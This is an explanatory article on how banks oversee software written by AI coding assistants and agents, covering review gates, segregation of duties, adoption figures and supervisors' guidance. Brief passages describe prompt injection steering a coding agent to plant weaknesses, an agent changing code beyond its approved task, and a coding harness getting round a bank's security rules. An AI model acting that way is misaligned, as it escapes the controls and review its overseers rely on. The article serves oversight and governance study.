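# Human oversight of AI-written software in banks: system design, code review and accountability

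## How banks change their software and what AI tools altered

Human oversight of AI-written software in banks is the set of roles, rules and checks that keep a bank's engineers in charge of programs written wholly or partly by AI tools. Banks depend on software to move payments, keep account balances and spot fraud, and they write and maintain a good deal of it themselves. Since about 2024, many of them have given their developers AI tools that produce code. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, still hold the bank and its managers responsible for how the software behaves. The subject is separate from the oversight of AI models that decide on loans or trades, because here AI writes ordinary program code, which then runs like any other.

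Banks already had established controls on software changes when AI tools arrived, and much of the current difficulty comes from fitting the tools into those controls.

### One change to a payments system

Suppose a bank wants to cut fraud by holding any payment above £5,000 to a payee the customer has never paid before until the customer confirms it in the bank's app. The fraud team files a request explaining why it wants the change, which systems the change affects and what could go wrong. From then on, the work falls under *change management*, the bank's process for requesting, testing, approving and recording changes to live systems.

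An engineer then designs the change. Some choices, such as the wording of the message on the customer's phone, are easy to undo, but others are harder. The payments system has to find out whether the customer has paid this payee before, so somebody must decide where the bank keeps that history and whether the payments system should query another system before every large payment. They must also decide what happens if that other system fails to respond. The bank can let the payment go and risk a fraud, or hold it and risk delaying a house purchase. Engineers use the word *architecture* for the decisions about a system that are hard to reverse, such as its parts, their connections and where it keeps data. The *system owner*, the named person responsible for the system's design, operation and risks, normally makes the final decision on them.

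The engineer then writes the code on a separate copy of the codebase, along with tests, which are small programs that check, for example, that the software stops a payment of £5,001 to a new payee and allows one of £4,999. When the change looks ready, the engineer opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared codebase that waits for review before anyone merges it. A colleague reads the added and deleted lines, and might notice that the code lets the payment through whenever the payee history does not load and ask whether the fraud team knows.

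Meanwhile the change enters the *delivery pipeline*, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases it. The pipeline runs the engineer's new tests and all the older ones, and scans for known security flaws. The bank then installs the new version in a test copy of the payments system, where the fraud staff try it out. A *review gate* is a point that a change cannot pass until a named person or an automated check approves it. The colleague's approval and the automated tests are both review gates. A payments system usually has one more before release, where a manager checks the test results, the timing (which should avoid payday) and the plan for undoing the change.

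Deployment, the step that puts the new version into live use, is often gradual. The pipeline first installs it for a small share of customers. Engineers watch how many payments the system holds and how many customers give up on them, and they put the old version back if the numbers look wrong. Some changes go through faster, and a correction to a help page may take only an afternoon.

### Why the author may not approve

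A colleague reviews each pull request partly because of *segregation of duties*, the rule that whoever makes a change may not approve it. The rule is older than software. In an accounts office, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also sign the cheque, because a clerk who did both could invent a company and pay it. A payments engineer has a similar opportunity, since one added line of code could exempt a friend's account from the hold. If a second person must approve the change, the engineer needs an accomplice. Banks commonly go further and deny developers direct access to live systems, so that their changes can reach those systems only through the pipeline. Review by a second person also catches honest mistakes that tests miss, because an engineer who misread the request will probably write tests that contain the same misreading.

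Banks also manage risk across many changes through an arrangement called the *three lines of defence*. The first line is the teams that run a risk, here the payments engineers, their managers and the system owner. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which don't build software. They write policies, such as requiring a plan for undoing every payments change, and challenge teams that don't fully follow them. The third line is internal audit. Auditors might take fifty of last year's changes, check that someone other than the author approved each one, and report the exceptions to the board. A reviewer from the payments team still belongs to the first line, so segregation of duties can work perfectly inside a team whose whole approach to risk is wrong, and it takes someone outside the team to see the problem.

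Banks had both arrangements long before AI tools because a software mistake in a bank quickly costs other people money. A bank may be unable to recall an instant payment seconds after sending it in error, and it has to account for the error to the customer and to supervisors. Both arrangements also depend on records. Auditors can check only the records of the change process, which named people as authors and approvers.

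### What the tools do and what the person still does

A *coding assistant* is an AI tool that suggests or writes code while a person directs each step. The simplest kind, a completion tool, predicts the next few words or lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The developer still does nearly everything, including choosing the approach, reading each suggestion and deciding where it goes. With a fuller assistant, the developer can ask in plain language for a function that checks whether a customer has paid an account before, get twenty lines back, and then ask why a test fails. The developer types much less but still decides what to do at each step.

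A *coding agent* takes a task, plans it, edits files, runs tests and submits a finished change. American Banker's mid-2025 article *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers* gives an example. A Citi developer tells Devin, an agent made by Cognition, to upgrade a software library, a package of ready-made code that many programs share. Devin finds the files that need to change, tests the likely effects, presents its findings to a person for approval, and generates and documents the changes. The developer still sets the task and judges the result. David Griffiths, Citi's chief technology officer, said the bank did not allow agents to deploy code, and that their suggestions went through automated testing and human review before a developer accepted them. This arrangement is *human-in-the-loop*, meaning that a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. In a *human-on-the-loop*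 arrangement, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each action.

Griffiths used Devin only for simple, repeatable jobs and advised against asking it to build a complicated feature from start to finish. The models behind such agents can answer the same request differently on different days, so Griffiths overstated the case in arguing that an agent, unlike a hundred developers, gives the same result every time. But for a patch needed in hundreds of programs, one agent working from one set of written standards will probably produce more consistent results than a hundred people.

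### How far banks have taken them up

Goldman Sachs gave its 12,000 developers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 2024 and was adding Devin, a coding agent, to developer teams in 2025, according to American Banker's *Goldman Sachs staff now write a million gen AI prompts a month*. Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, put the average gain in developer productivity at 20% and was still working out how much agents would add. In October 2026, Goldman barred most staff outside engineering from using advanced AI coding tools, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*.

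Citi began giving Copilot to its 40,000 developers around the middle of 2024 and began using Devin a year later. Griffiths estimated that regular Copilot users became 5% to 15% more productive, while agents finished certain tasks between two and twenty times as fast. However, a twentyfold gain on library upgrades is weak evidence of how much agents speed up a developer's other work. Citizens, a smaller bank in Rhode Island, has given Copilot's coding agent to 800 people, about half its developers, according to its chief information officer in American Banker's *How Citi, Citizens, TD deploy AI agents without upsetting humans*.

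These figures count people who have access, not people who use the tools. The broadest survey of the industry is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covered 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Software engineering was the most mature use of AI, with 42% of firms having fully deployed it and another 33% piloting or developing it. Process automation was slightly more common overall, at 79%, but only 32% of firms had fully deployed it. Fintechs, the younger technology-led firms, were more likely than traditional institutions to use AI for software, by 84% to 72%. Firms volunteered to take part and assessed their own progress, and only 49 of the 352 had more than 5,000 employees. The survey is therefore a fair guide to the sector but a weaker one to big banks with decades-old payments systems.

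Two UK supervisors, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published a survey on 26 October 2026 in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents. Coding agents were among the most widely deployed types, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the firms, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. These percentages cover agents for every purpose, so they do not show how much autonomy coding agents have.

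It is harder to measure how much of a bank's code AI writes. The British bank NatWest put its share at around 35% for 2025 in *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology*, with more than 12,000 coders using AI. It did not explain how it counted, and the figure could change a good deal depending on whether it includes lines that an assistant suggested and a developer then rewrote. Jacobs reported in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google's share rose from about a quarter in October 2024 to half by late 2025 and 75% in 2026. NatWest's figure is probably already too low, because early in 2026 the bank was extending agent-led engineering to all its developers after trials in which, by its own account, productivity rose tenfold.

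### What the old process took for granted

Argenti saw no need for a different process for AI-written code. Goldman already had code reviews and automatic controls in its pipeline, so it was "almost indifferent if it is a human or if it is an AI", because both had to meet the same standard. Much of this is right. If the payment hold fails to stop a transfer of £5,001, the test catches it whoever wrote the code. But parts of the old process relied on facts about human authors that nobody had needed to write into the rules.

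When engineers wrote code by hand, the author of a change understood it. An engineer writing a payment hold had to decide what happens when the payee history does not load. The decision may have been a bad one, but a reviewer could ask about it and get an answer. An AI agent may make that decision somewhere in four hundred lines of code without the engineer ever learning that there was a question. The reviewer is then the first person to think about it, if anyone does, and when the system malfunctions, the engineer on call has nobody who can explain the decision.

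Russia's FinTech Association surveyed its members in 2026 on their use of AI in software development. About 68% of the firms used "vibe coding", in which a developer describes a task in ordinary language and accepts the resulting code without going through its logic, according to CNews' *96% лидеров финтех-рынка уже применяют искусственный интеллект в разработке ПО* (2026). People in the industry have begun to talk of a "vibe-coding hangover", in which the code works but the team cannot explain why it was written that way or find and fix its hidden faults. In the same survey, 45% of firms thought AI made development considerably faster, and 41% reported that quality fell at the same time. The problem is not entirely new, since banks run plenty of code whose developers retired years ago. Citi has used its agents to write documentation for such code.

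Reviewing also used to be the quick part. If a change takes two days to write and an hour to read, one reviewer can keep up with a dozen authors, and the slow pace of writing incidentally limits how much reaches the reviewer. At the top of Griffiths's range, a twentyfold speed-up, writing the change takes about fifty minutes and reading it becomes the longer job. Citizens had outside firms use AI to rewrite its mortgage system, which has millions of lines of code, and move it to the cloud in six weeks. Even if the system had only two million lines, that would be more than 65,000 per working day. Engineers can check a rewrite like this by running the old program beside the new one and comparing the results, but a new feature has no old program to compare it with.

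The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make manual review "increasingly ineffective". It based this judgement on a survey of firms' perceptions rather than on measurements of reviews. Of the financial firms surveyed, 55% named the loss of human oversight as a top risk.

Segregation of duties relies on different people writing and approving a change, but the author may now be an AI agent. If an engineer gives an agent a task and then approves its pull request, the record lists a separate author and approver even though one person controlled the whole change. That engineer could exempt a friend's account from a check without an accomplice. Having a second agent review the code helps little if both agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes. If an agent works under the engineer's own login, the record lists a human author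 who may not have read the code. To establish what happened, an auditor needs a *provenance record*, the stored evidence of who or what wrote a change, from which instructions, and who approved it.

Executives disagree about whether to think of an AI agent that writes code as a colleague. Argenti called Devin "a virtual colleague" and talked of staffing projects with a mix of humans and "virtuals". Griffiths was wary of such language, saying that agents are "not people, they're not employees, they're technology systems", which need identities, access rights and quality checks. Griffiths's view seems more useful for control, because the old process relied on a human colleague who could explain a decision afterwards and lose a job over it. When an agent writes the code, the bank has to get that explanation and accountability from the person who set the task or the person who approved the result.

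## What supervisors require of bank software and say about AI-written code

The binding rules on bank software make no exception for AI-written code. A bank that releases such code must test it, approve it and keep records of it, as it would for code its engineers wrote. Since late 2025, several supervisors have also commented directly on AI-written code. Their comments are mostly short and appear in papers and letters with much less legal force than the rules.

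### Rules that apply whoever wrote the code

The EU's rules are the most specific about how banks develop and change their software. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and most other EU financial firms since January 2025, makes a bank's board ultimately responsible for the risks of its computer systems. It leaves much of the detail to a second law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable" in every member state, so it needs no national legislation.

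Article 16, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 ICT systems acquisition, development, and maintenance* (2024), requires firms to "develop, document and implement a policy governing the acquisition, development, and maintenance" of their systems. *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a guidance paper on the technology risks of AI from the German financial supervisor BaFin, describes the more practical duties. Before source code goes live, a bank must check it with static tests, which examine the code without running it, and dynamic tests, which run it and observe what it does. The amount of testing must match the importance of the business process, so a payments system needs more testing than a staff canteen app. The bank must also test code from suppliers and, where possible, from open-source projects. Article 16 applies equally to programs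 that staff build outside the IT department.

These duties do not clearly require a person to read the code line by line. Article 16 treats source code checks largely as testing, much of which a bank could do with automated tools.

Article 17 covers changes and gives people a larger role. According to BaFin, it requires an independent check of each change, documented tests, a fallback if the change fails, and a procedure for emergencies. The functions that approve a change must be independent of those that request it or carry it out. This addresses much of the problem of an engineer who gives a task to a coding agent and then approves the agent's pull request. The engineer helped to request or carry out the change and so should not approve it, whoever is recorded as the author. However, the article refers to functions rather than individuals, which leaves banks some room to argue that a colleague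 on the same team is independent enough.

Banks that handle card payments must also meet a private standard, PCI DSS (the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard), which the card networks enforce through contracts. Requirement 6.2.3 covers software that a firm builds for itself or orders to its own specification. The firm must review the code for security flaws before release and correct any it finds. Automated tools may do the review. If people do it, the reviewer must know secure coding and be someone other than the author, and management must also approve the change. An engineer who prompts an agent and then reads its output could claim to satisfy this, because the agent wrote the code. The rule is worded as if every author were human, but the claim looks weak because the rule is meant to bring in a second person.

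US supervisors rely more on guidance for their examiners, the staff who inspect banks. The software development part of their joint handbook, which they revised in 2024, describes sound practice in secure coding, testing and change control but creates no requirements. Section 500.8 of New York's cybersecurity regulation does require the firms the state licenses to have "written procedures, guidelines and standards" for the secure development of in-house applications, as the law firm Sidley explains in *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*. Firms must also have procedures for testing the security of applications they buy.

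### Four supervisors on AI-written code

Besides BaFin, three supervisors have addressed AI-written code. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) discussed it in a letter to all the firms it supervises, and the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) in a letter to security chiefs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, briefly mentioned it in a framework for its examiners.

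| Supervisor | Date | Legal force | On AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFin, Germany | 18 December 2025 | Voluntary aid; sets no supervisory expectations | The same rules apply whether people or machines produce the code |
| APRA, Australia | April 2026 | Expectations under existing standards, with a warning of enforcement | Expects "robust security testing across AI‑generated code, software components and libraries" |
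| NYDFS, New York | 21 May 2026 | Advice linked to a binding regulation; no new rules | Secure programming may include "additional testing and validation procedures, including human oversight", before release (quoted by Sidley) |
| OCC, United States | 4 November 2026 | Resource for examiners; no new requirements | Lists code assistance among its examples of AI use |

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of US state regulators, also issued its own AI framework for state examiners in September 2026, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

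### BaFin's one new check

BaFin gave AI-written code one paragraph in a 38-page paper that is mostly about banks that run AI systems. It said that the same rules apply and identified one new difficulty, that generated code may call AI functions the person using the tool doesn't know about.

A developer who asks a coding assistant for a routine that sorts customers' payment queries by subject might get a dozen lines that send each query to an outside language model and use the answer. Even if the routine passes its tests, the bank now depends on an AI supplier that nobody assessed, and its customers' messages are leaving its systems. BaFin warned that a call like this can turn a program the bank planned as ordinary software into an AI system, with all the duties that apply to one. Static analysis can often find such a call because the connection to the outside service appears in the code.

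BaFin's other suggestions are milder, and it presented them as optional. A deeper analysis of the source code, covering its quality and whether a person can follow and understand it, can provide extra security, and adequate documentation helps with later testing. These suggestions come closest to addressing the problem of code that works but that nobody on the team can explain.

BaFin also pointed out that AI assistants let business departments build complex applications without the IT department. The rules on skills and testing apply to those departments too. A fraud analyst who generates a working tool in an afternoon therefore needs to be able to test it, which is much harder than generating it.

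BaFin based the paper partly on conversations with firms and called it a voluntary aid that neither sets supervisory expectations nor gives a binding interpretation of DORA. The law firm Jones Day (2026) nevertheless presented it to English-speaking clients as a statement of BaFin's expectations, and singled out AI-assisted code generation as a possible source of "hidden dependencies or vulnerabilities". In practice, banks will probably also treat the paper as a statement of expectations. A bank can lawfully ignore BaFin's suggestion about comprehensible code, but it must still do the static testing, because Article 16 requires it.

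### What APRA found in large firms

The Australian letter is the most useful of the four because it is based on inspection. In late 2025 APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees used AI, and it published its findings for the whole industry the following April. Many of the firms were trialling or introducing AI in software engineering.

APRA reported that the volume and speed of AI-assisted development was straining "the effectiveness of change and release management controls". It did not say how many firms had the problem or whether any faulty release resulted. The strain probably comes from approvers having more releases to check. A manager who approves twenty releases a week and spends fifteen minutes on each needs five hours. If coding agents raise the number to a hundred, the same care takes twenty-five hours. The manager can hold up the releases, share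 the work with colleagues who know the system less well, or spend three minutes on each. In the last case, the bank still follows its process and every release has a named approver, but the reviews catch fewer faults, which fits APRA's concern about "effectiveness".

APRA found gaps in what the firms' security testing covered, both for their own AI and for attacks by people using AI. For example, a bank might hire testers to break into its mobile app every year but never have them attack the coding agent that helps write the app. APRA listed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI tool reads, among the common routes of attack. An agent that reads a file containing such instructions could add a weakness to the code without its user noticing. APRA also found that firms had not yet adjusted their identity and access controls to nonhuman users such as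 AI agents, and that they struggled to fix vulnerabilities as fast as they now found them.

The weakness in auditing may be the hardest to fix. APRA found that many internal audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly in areas such as AI-assisted code generation. As a result, they often checked the AI only after the firm had deployed it. An auditor who knows little about programming can still compare the names of the author and approver on a sample of changes, but must be able to read code to judge whether the approver could have understood four hundred generated lines.

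As the number of changes grows, a sample of the same size can also miss more faulty ones. If an auditor checks fifty randomly chosen changes and finds no fault, the true share of faulty changes could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. That allows for about 60 faulty changes a year at a bank that makes 1,000 changes, and about 600 at a bank that makes 10,000. APRA criticised sample-based checks for a different reason, that they suit AI models badly because models change and degrade over time. That criticism applies more to the coding tool than to the program it wrote, because merged code stays the same until somebody changes it.

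APRA criticised firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology", while BaFin held that the same rules apply to human and machine code. Both can be right, because APRA had in mind features such as adaptive behaviour and bias, which belong to AI systems and not to the ordinary programs they write. Where APRA did discuss AI-assisted development, its concern was the volume of code and who was able to check it. A bank can keep its rules and still need more reviewers, better tests and different auditors to comply with them.

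APRA created no new standard, and it was still considering whether it needed one. But it told firms what it expected of them, including risk and audit teams with the technical ability to assess AI independently. It also warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. The letter is limited as evidence because APRA chose large firms, did not name them, and visited them when coding agents were less widespread than they are now.

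### New York asks for speed and for human oversight

In May 2026, NYDFS sent security chiefs a letter mainly warning that the newest AI models can find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can. The letter also mentions AI-generated code under secure programming practices, one of four areas for improvement. It applies to firms including New York-chartered banks, the New York branches of foreign banks, and insurers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

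New York was the only one of the four to ask explicitly for human oversight of AI-generated code. The request is loosely worded. The sentence Sidley quotes begins with "may include", and New York didn't specify in its letter whether the human should read the code, approve the test results or only be able to stop the release.

Both law firms say the letter makes no new rules but advise clients to take it seriously. Sidley notes that the department has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, the settlements in which a firm accepts penalties for breaking the cybersecurity regulation. The regulation also requires firms to review their risk assessments at least once a year and whenever a change in technology materially alters their risk. A bank that hands much of its programming to agents would find it hard to argue that nothing material has changed. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners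 to ask any firm that uses AI to write or repair code "what testing, validation, and human-oversight procedures apply before deployment to production".

Two of the department's recommendations can conflict. It told firms to consider fixing known vulnerabilities faster, since attackers now need less time to exploit them, and an AI tool that writes the patch is an obvious way to do that. It also advised them to add checks before AI-generated code goes live. A bank with an exploitable flaw in its payments system can't easily do both. The EU's Article 17 partly resolves this with procedures for emergency changes, which let a bank release an urgent fix quickly and complete the assessment afterwards. That works when emergencies are rare, but if AI tools find serious flaws every week, banks would use the emergency procedures routinely and fall behind on the assessments.

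### Why the US model risk guidance leaves out generative AI

Since 2011, US supervisors have issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a calculation that is wrong or misused. They advise banks to have qualified people independently examine a model's theory and data and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026, and the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI.

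The agencies gave their reason in one sentence. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and "as such" fall outside the scope. The agencies didn't explain why novelty should put a technology outside guidance on risk. One plausible explanation is that the guidance suits a different kind of tool. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A bank can check a credit model's estimate of the chance of default by counting the defaults two years later, but a coding assistant produces a program, so there is no estimate to compare with an outcome.

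The finished program would fall outside the guidance in any case, because the agencies excluded deterministic rule-based software, meaning programs that give the same output for the same input, unless statistical, economic or financial theories underlie it. The payment hold from the previous section, which stops any first payment above £5,000, is such a program. It isn't a model under the guidance, whether an engineer or an agent writes it. If the agencies had kept generative AI in scope, the guidance would have covered the coding tool at most, and the code would have remained under ordinary change management.

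The exclusion still annoyed some bankers. A column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complained that banks must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The complaint is fair, but including AI would not have given banks firm rules, because the new guidance creates no enforceable standards and the OCC told banks they would not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies promised to ask the industry for information about its use of generative and agentic AI.

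### The OCC framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced a framework on banks' use of "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI. The announcement, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the framework as support for examiners who evaluate how banks use the technology in ordinary business. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out.

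The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses, as do other law firms, that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. Departing from the framework does not by itself justify a formal finding against a bank. The wording is cautious throughout. The OCC writes that "a bank's control intensity could increase" with the potential consequences of failure, whereas APRA would have written that it expects the increase.

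The OCC arranged sixteen topics under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The pillars are general, but they apply readily to a coding agent that upgrades a software library across a bank's programs. An examiner might ask what the agent may touch (purpose), what would happen if the upgrade broke something (risk), what stops the agent from going beyond its task (control), who watches the agent and answers for it (oversight), how the bank would detect and reverse a bad upgrade (resilience), and what evidence the bank has that all this works (assurance).

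The OCC judges a tool's risk by what it can do and what happens if it goes wrong, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that can install code on a live payments system deserves more attention than a more capable agent that can only open a pull request. The OCC's illustrative risk tiers put code assistance in two different tiers for much the same reason.

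When an AI system acts outside its approved purpose, that may be "a control failure even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", according to the OCC wording quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). For example, an agent upgrading the library might also correct a clumsy date calculation in the same file. The correction may be good and pass the tests, but the request that managers approved doesn't mention it, and a reviewer who expects a library upgrade may skim past it. On the OCC's reasoning, an examiner could object to that change without finding any bug.

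The passages on human oversight matter most for code review. The OCC uses the terms human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as engineers do, and in Morrison Foerster's summary a person on the loop has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". According to the National Law Review, the OCC says that for either arrangement to be effective, a reviewer may need the expertise to judge the work, enough information about it, the capacity to do the job, and the authority to reject, change or halt it. High volumes of approvals and monitoring that leaves too little time to step in can both undermine oversight. Crowell & Moring advises banks not to let human roles shrink to "a nominal click".

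Capacity is the unusual item here, because banks have long checked that a reviewer is qualified, independent and authorised but have less often asked whether the reviewer has enough time. An engineer who approves forty pull requests in an eight-hour day has an average of twelve minutes for each, assuming no breaks or other work. The bank's records contain the numbers for this calculation, and an examiner who takes the OCC's remark seriously could ask for them.

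The OCC applied a version of this control to its own document, disclosing that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human".

### How much review is enough

All four supervisors leave the bank responsible for its software, whichever tool wrote it, and want more checking where failure would do more harm. None specifies how much checking is enough. The BaFin and OCC documents set no requirements. APRA asked for robust testing and New York for human oversight, and both left the rest to the bank.

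Supervisors have good reasons to keep the standard vague. A rule that one person must read every changed line would waste reviewers' time on help pages without reducing the risk in payments. A limit on lines per reviewer would encourage engineers to split a large change into small ones that each look harmless. Any number would also soon be out of date, since the tools change every few months. But a bank that has to guess the standard may learn it only after a failure, from an examiner who already knows which line was wrong and so is likely to think the review was too short.

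The requirements are also vague on questions that a number wouldn't settle. A bank might have a second AI agent review the first one's code, then ask a person who may never see the code to approve the second agent's report. It is unclear whether that counts as human oversight in New York, or as an independent check under Article 17. The OCC's conditions offer the best available test, because a person who sees only a favourable report may lack the information to reject the change.

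Executives at the Bank of England and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, called human approval of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI, Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before generative AI.

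The argument for making someone responsible for a whole system has some force in software. Forty reviewers can each approve a sound change to a payments system, and together the changes can still make it release money it should hold, a fault no single reviewer had the chance to see. But each change still needs checking, since the system's owner can hardly vouch for changes that nobody read properly.

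## Who may generate code and what the tools may touch

Before any code is written, a bank can reduce the number of problems reviewers will need to catch by limiting who gets AI coding tools and which files, data and systems the tools can reach. For example, an agent without a password for the payments database can't damage it, even if it misreads its task.

### What five banks allow

Large banks have made different choices, and Goldman Sachs reversed its own within months. The table shows where five banks stood in late 2026.

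| Bank | Who has AI coding tools | What other staff may build |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Engineers and some quantitative staff | Nothing with these tools since October 2026 |
| BNY | Engineers, with many others asking | AI agents on the bank's own platform |
| MUFG | Developers, through set-ups the bank controls | In one compliance unit, parts of its own system |
| Deutsche Bank | More than 15,000 developers | Prototypes at an annual event |
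| JPMorgan's consumer bank | Engineers | Software, alongside engineers |

By 2024 Goldman had banned ChatGPT and put all its generative AI on one internal platform, with controls to stop models from showing employees data they weren't allowed to see, according to Mint's *Goldman Sachs deploys its first generative AI tool across the firm*. It later let bankers and traders use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and GitHub's tools. Traders used them to follow clients' trading and model market changes. In July 2026 Argenti was still praising what non-technical staff had built, but in October the bank limited the tools to engineers and its "strats", whose work spans trading, quantitative research and software.

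A Goldman spokesperson told Bloomberg, in the story NDTV carried, that the bank lets different parts of the firm try a tool, weighs factors "including productivity and risk management", and then gives it to the people best suited to use it. The spokesperson mentioned no incident in that statement, so the reversal is weak evidence that traders' programs caused harm. Cost may have mattered too. AI companies increasingly charge by use, and Deutsche Bank already gives its engineers quotas and asks them to show value before raising those quotas, according to Business Standard's *AI accelerating projects, clearing work backlogs*.

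BNY, a New York bank that looks after securities for other institutions, encourages most of its staff to build AI agents. Sarthak Pattanaik, its chief data and AI officer, told OpenAI (2025), one of the bank's suppliers, that AI was "too transformative" for anything but a common platform, which BNY calls Eliza. Fortune (2024) reported that the bank also hoped the platform would help prevent employees from accidentally leaking client data. Staff must complete training before they use Eliza, and the agents they build there run inside its controls. Agents were private at first, but certain teams can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues. A release board reviews AI projects again before they go into production. By April 2026 more than half of BNY's employees were building agents, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026).

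BNY restricts access to general programming tools more tightly. Jason Valentino, its head of software engineering strategy, said in DX's *Mapping the new SDLC at BNY* that the bank had 8,000 engineers and probably another 4,000 people who wanted Claude and Windsurf, another AI coding tool. Neither BNY nor Goldman gives coding tools to everyone, but BNY gives the rest of its staff something else to build with.

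The Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) built its own version of Claude Code because the original was too effective at reaching information and getting round the bank's security and compliance rules, according to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*. Stu Taylor, who heads AI for MUFG's markets business outside Japan, called Claude Code phenomenal but said that publicly available harnesses (the software around a model that lets it open files and run commands) were hard to control.

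Yet MUFG's main banking subsidiary also uses Claude Code itself in system development, as FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026) reported on 2 December. According to the report, the bank uses it through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that supplies AI models. The two arrangements probably address different risks. Bedrock helps the bank control where its data goes when the tool calls the model, but does much less to control which files the harness opens on a developer's computer, which seems to have been Taylor's complaint.

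Deutsche Bank relies more on the person using the tool. It gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers, by PYMNTS's count. Reeves (2026), who runs the bank's engineering platforms, explained in *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking* that even a minor mistake in bank software can hurt a customer at a bad moment, so the bank never lets developers deploy AI-generated code without review and holds them accountable for every line. Reeves added that developers first took only selected suggestions from the tools, which can now solve whole design problems. Answering for a complete design generated all at once takes a developer much more work than answering for ten suggested lines, and the bank's rule doesn't include extra time for it.

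JPMorgan asked roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists to make AI part of their regular work, and managers track how often they use it, according to AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026). This pressure gives engineers a reason to generate code whether or not the task needs it. Gill Haus, chief information officer of the group's consumer bank, Chase, said in TechTarget's *How AI is changing software development at JPMorgan Chase* that non-engineers "absolutely should" use the tools to solve business problems, working closely with engineers.

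### The spreadsheet precedent

The argument for letting other staff build software is that they know what it should do, and much of that is lost when they explain it to someone else. One MUFG unit, which checks the group's global investments against US banking law, kept records on tens of thousands of holdings in Microsoft Excel and Access, partly by hand. It commissioned a system on a low-code platform, where developers assemble programs largely from ready-made parts. The system met every requirement, but staff still wished some of it worked differently, according to @IT's *三菱UFJフィナンシャルG、業務部門がリリース後に抱く「本当はこうしたかった」をどう解消？*. So a specialist named Tanaka learned to build a screen by working beside an experienced developer, then took on a feature that had dropped off the project's priority list. AI tools make this much easier, since Tanaka's successor could simply describe the feature to one.

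The argument against comes from the same Excel files. Banks call programs that staff build for themselves outside the IT department *end-user computing*, and spreadsheets are the usual example. They spread because anyone could make one without approval. A spreadsheet that began as one analyst's calculation might feed a report to supervisors five years later, even though it had no tests or named owner and its author had left.

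The best-known case is from 2012, when a JPMorgan unit in London lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. By the bank's own account, published in 2013, the unit had moved to a new risk model that ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data from one to another by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 4% to 6%, it would have given 20% (2 divided by 10) instead of 40% (2 divided by 5). The mistake halved every movement and made the positions look safer than they were. It didn't cause the trades, but it was the kind of mistake that a second reader or a simple test would have found.

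PYMNTS's *Vibe Coding Breaks Into Banking Before Regulators Can React* describes a similar danger in AI-built programs. In its example, a compliance analyst has an AI assistant write a monitoring tool. The tool may work, and may even be better than something a programmer wrote in a hurry. The larger worry is that if hundreds of employees did the same, the bank would have inconsistent controls, undocumented connections between programs and no clear owners.

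Someone who builds a spreadsheet at least types the formulas, but an analyst who prompts a coding agent may never see the code it writes. The generated program can also log in to other systems and change records there. It is easier to control than a spreadsheet, but only if the analyst puts it in the bank's shared codebase, where the delivery pipeline can test it and keep every earlier version.

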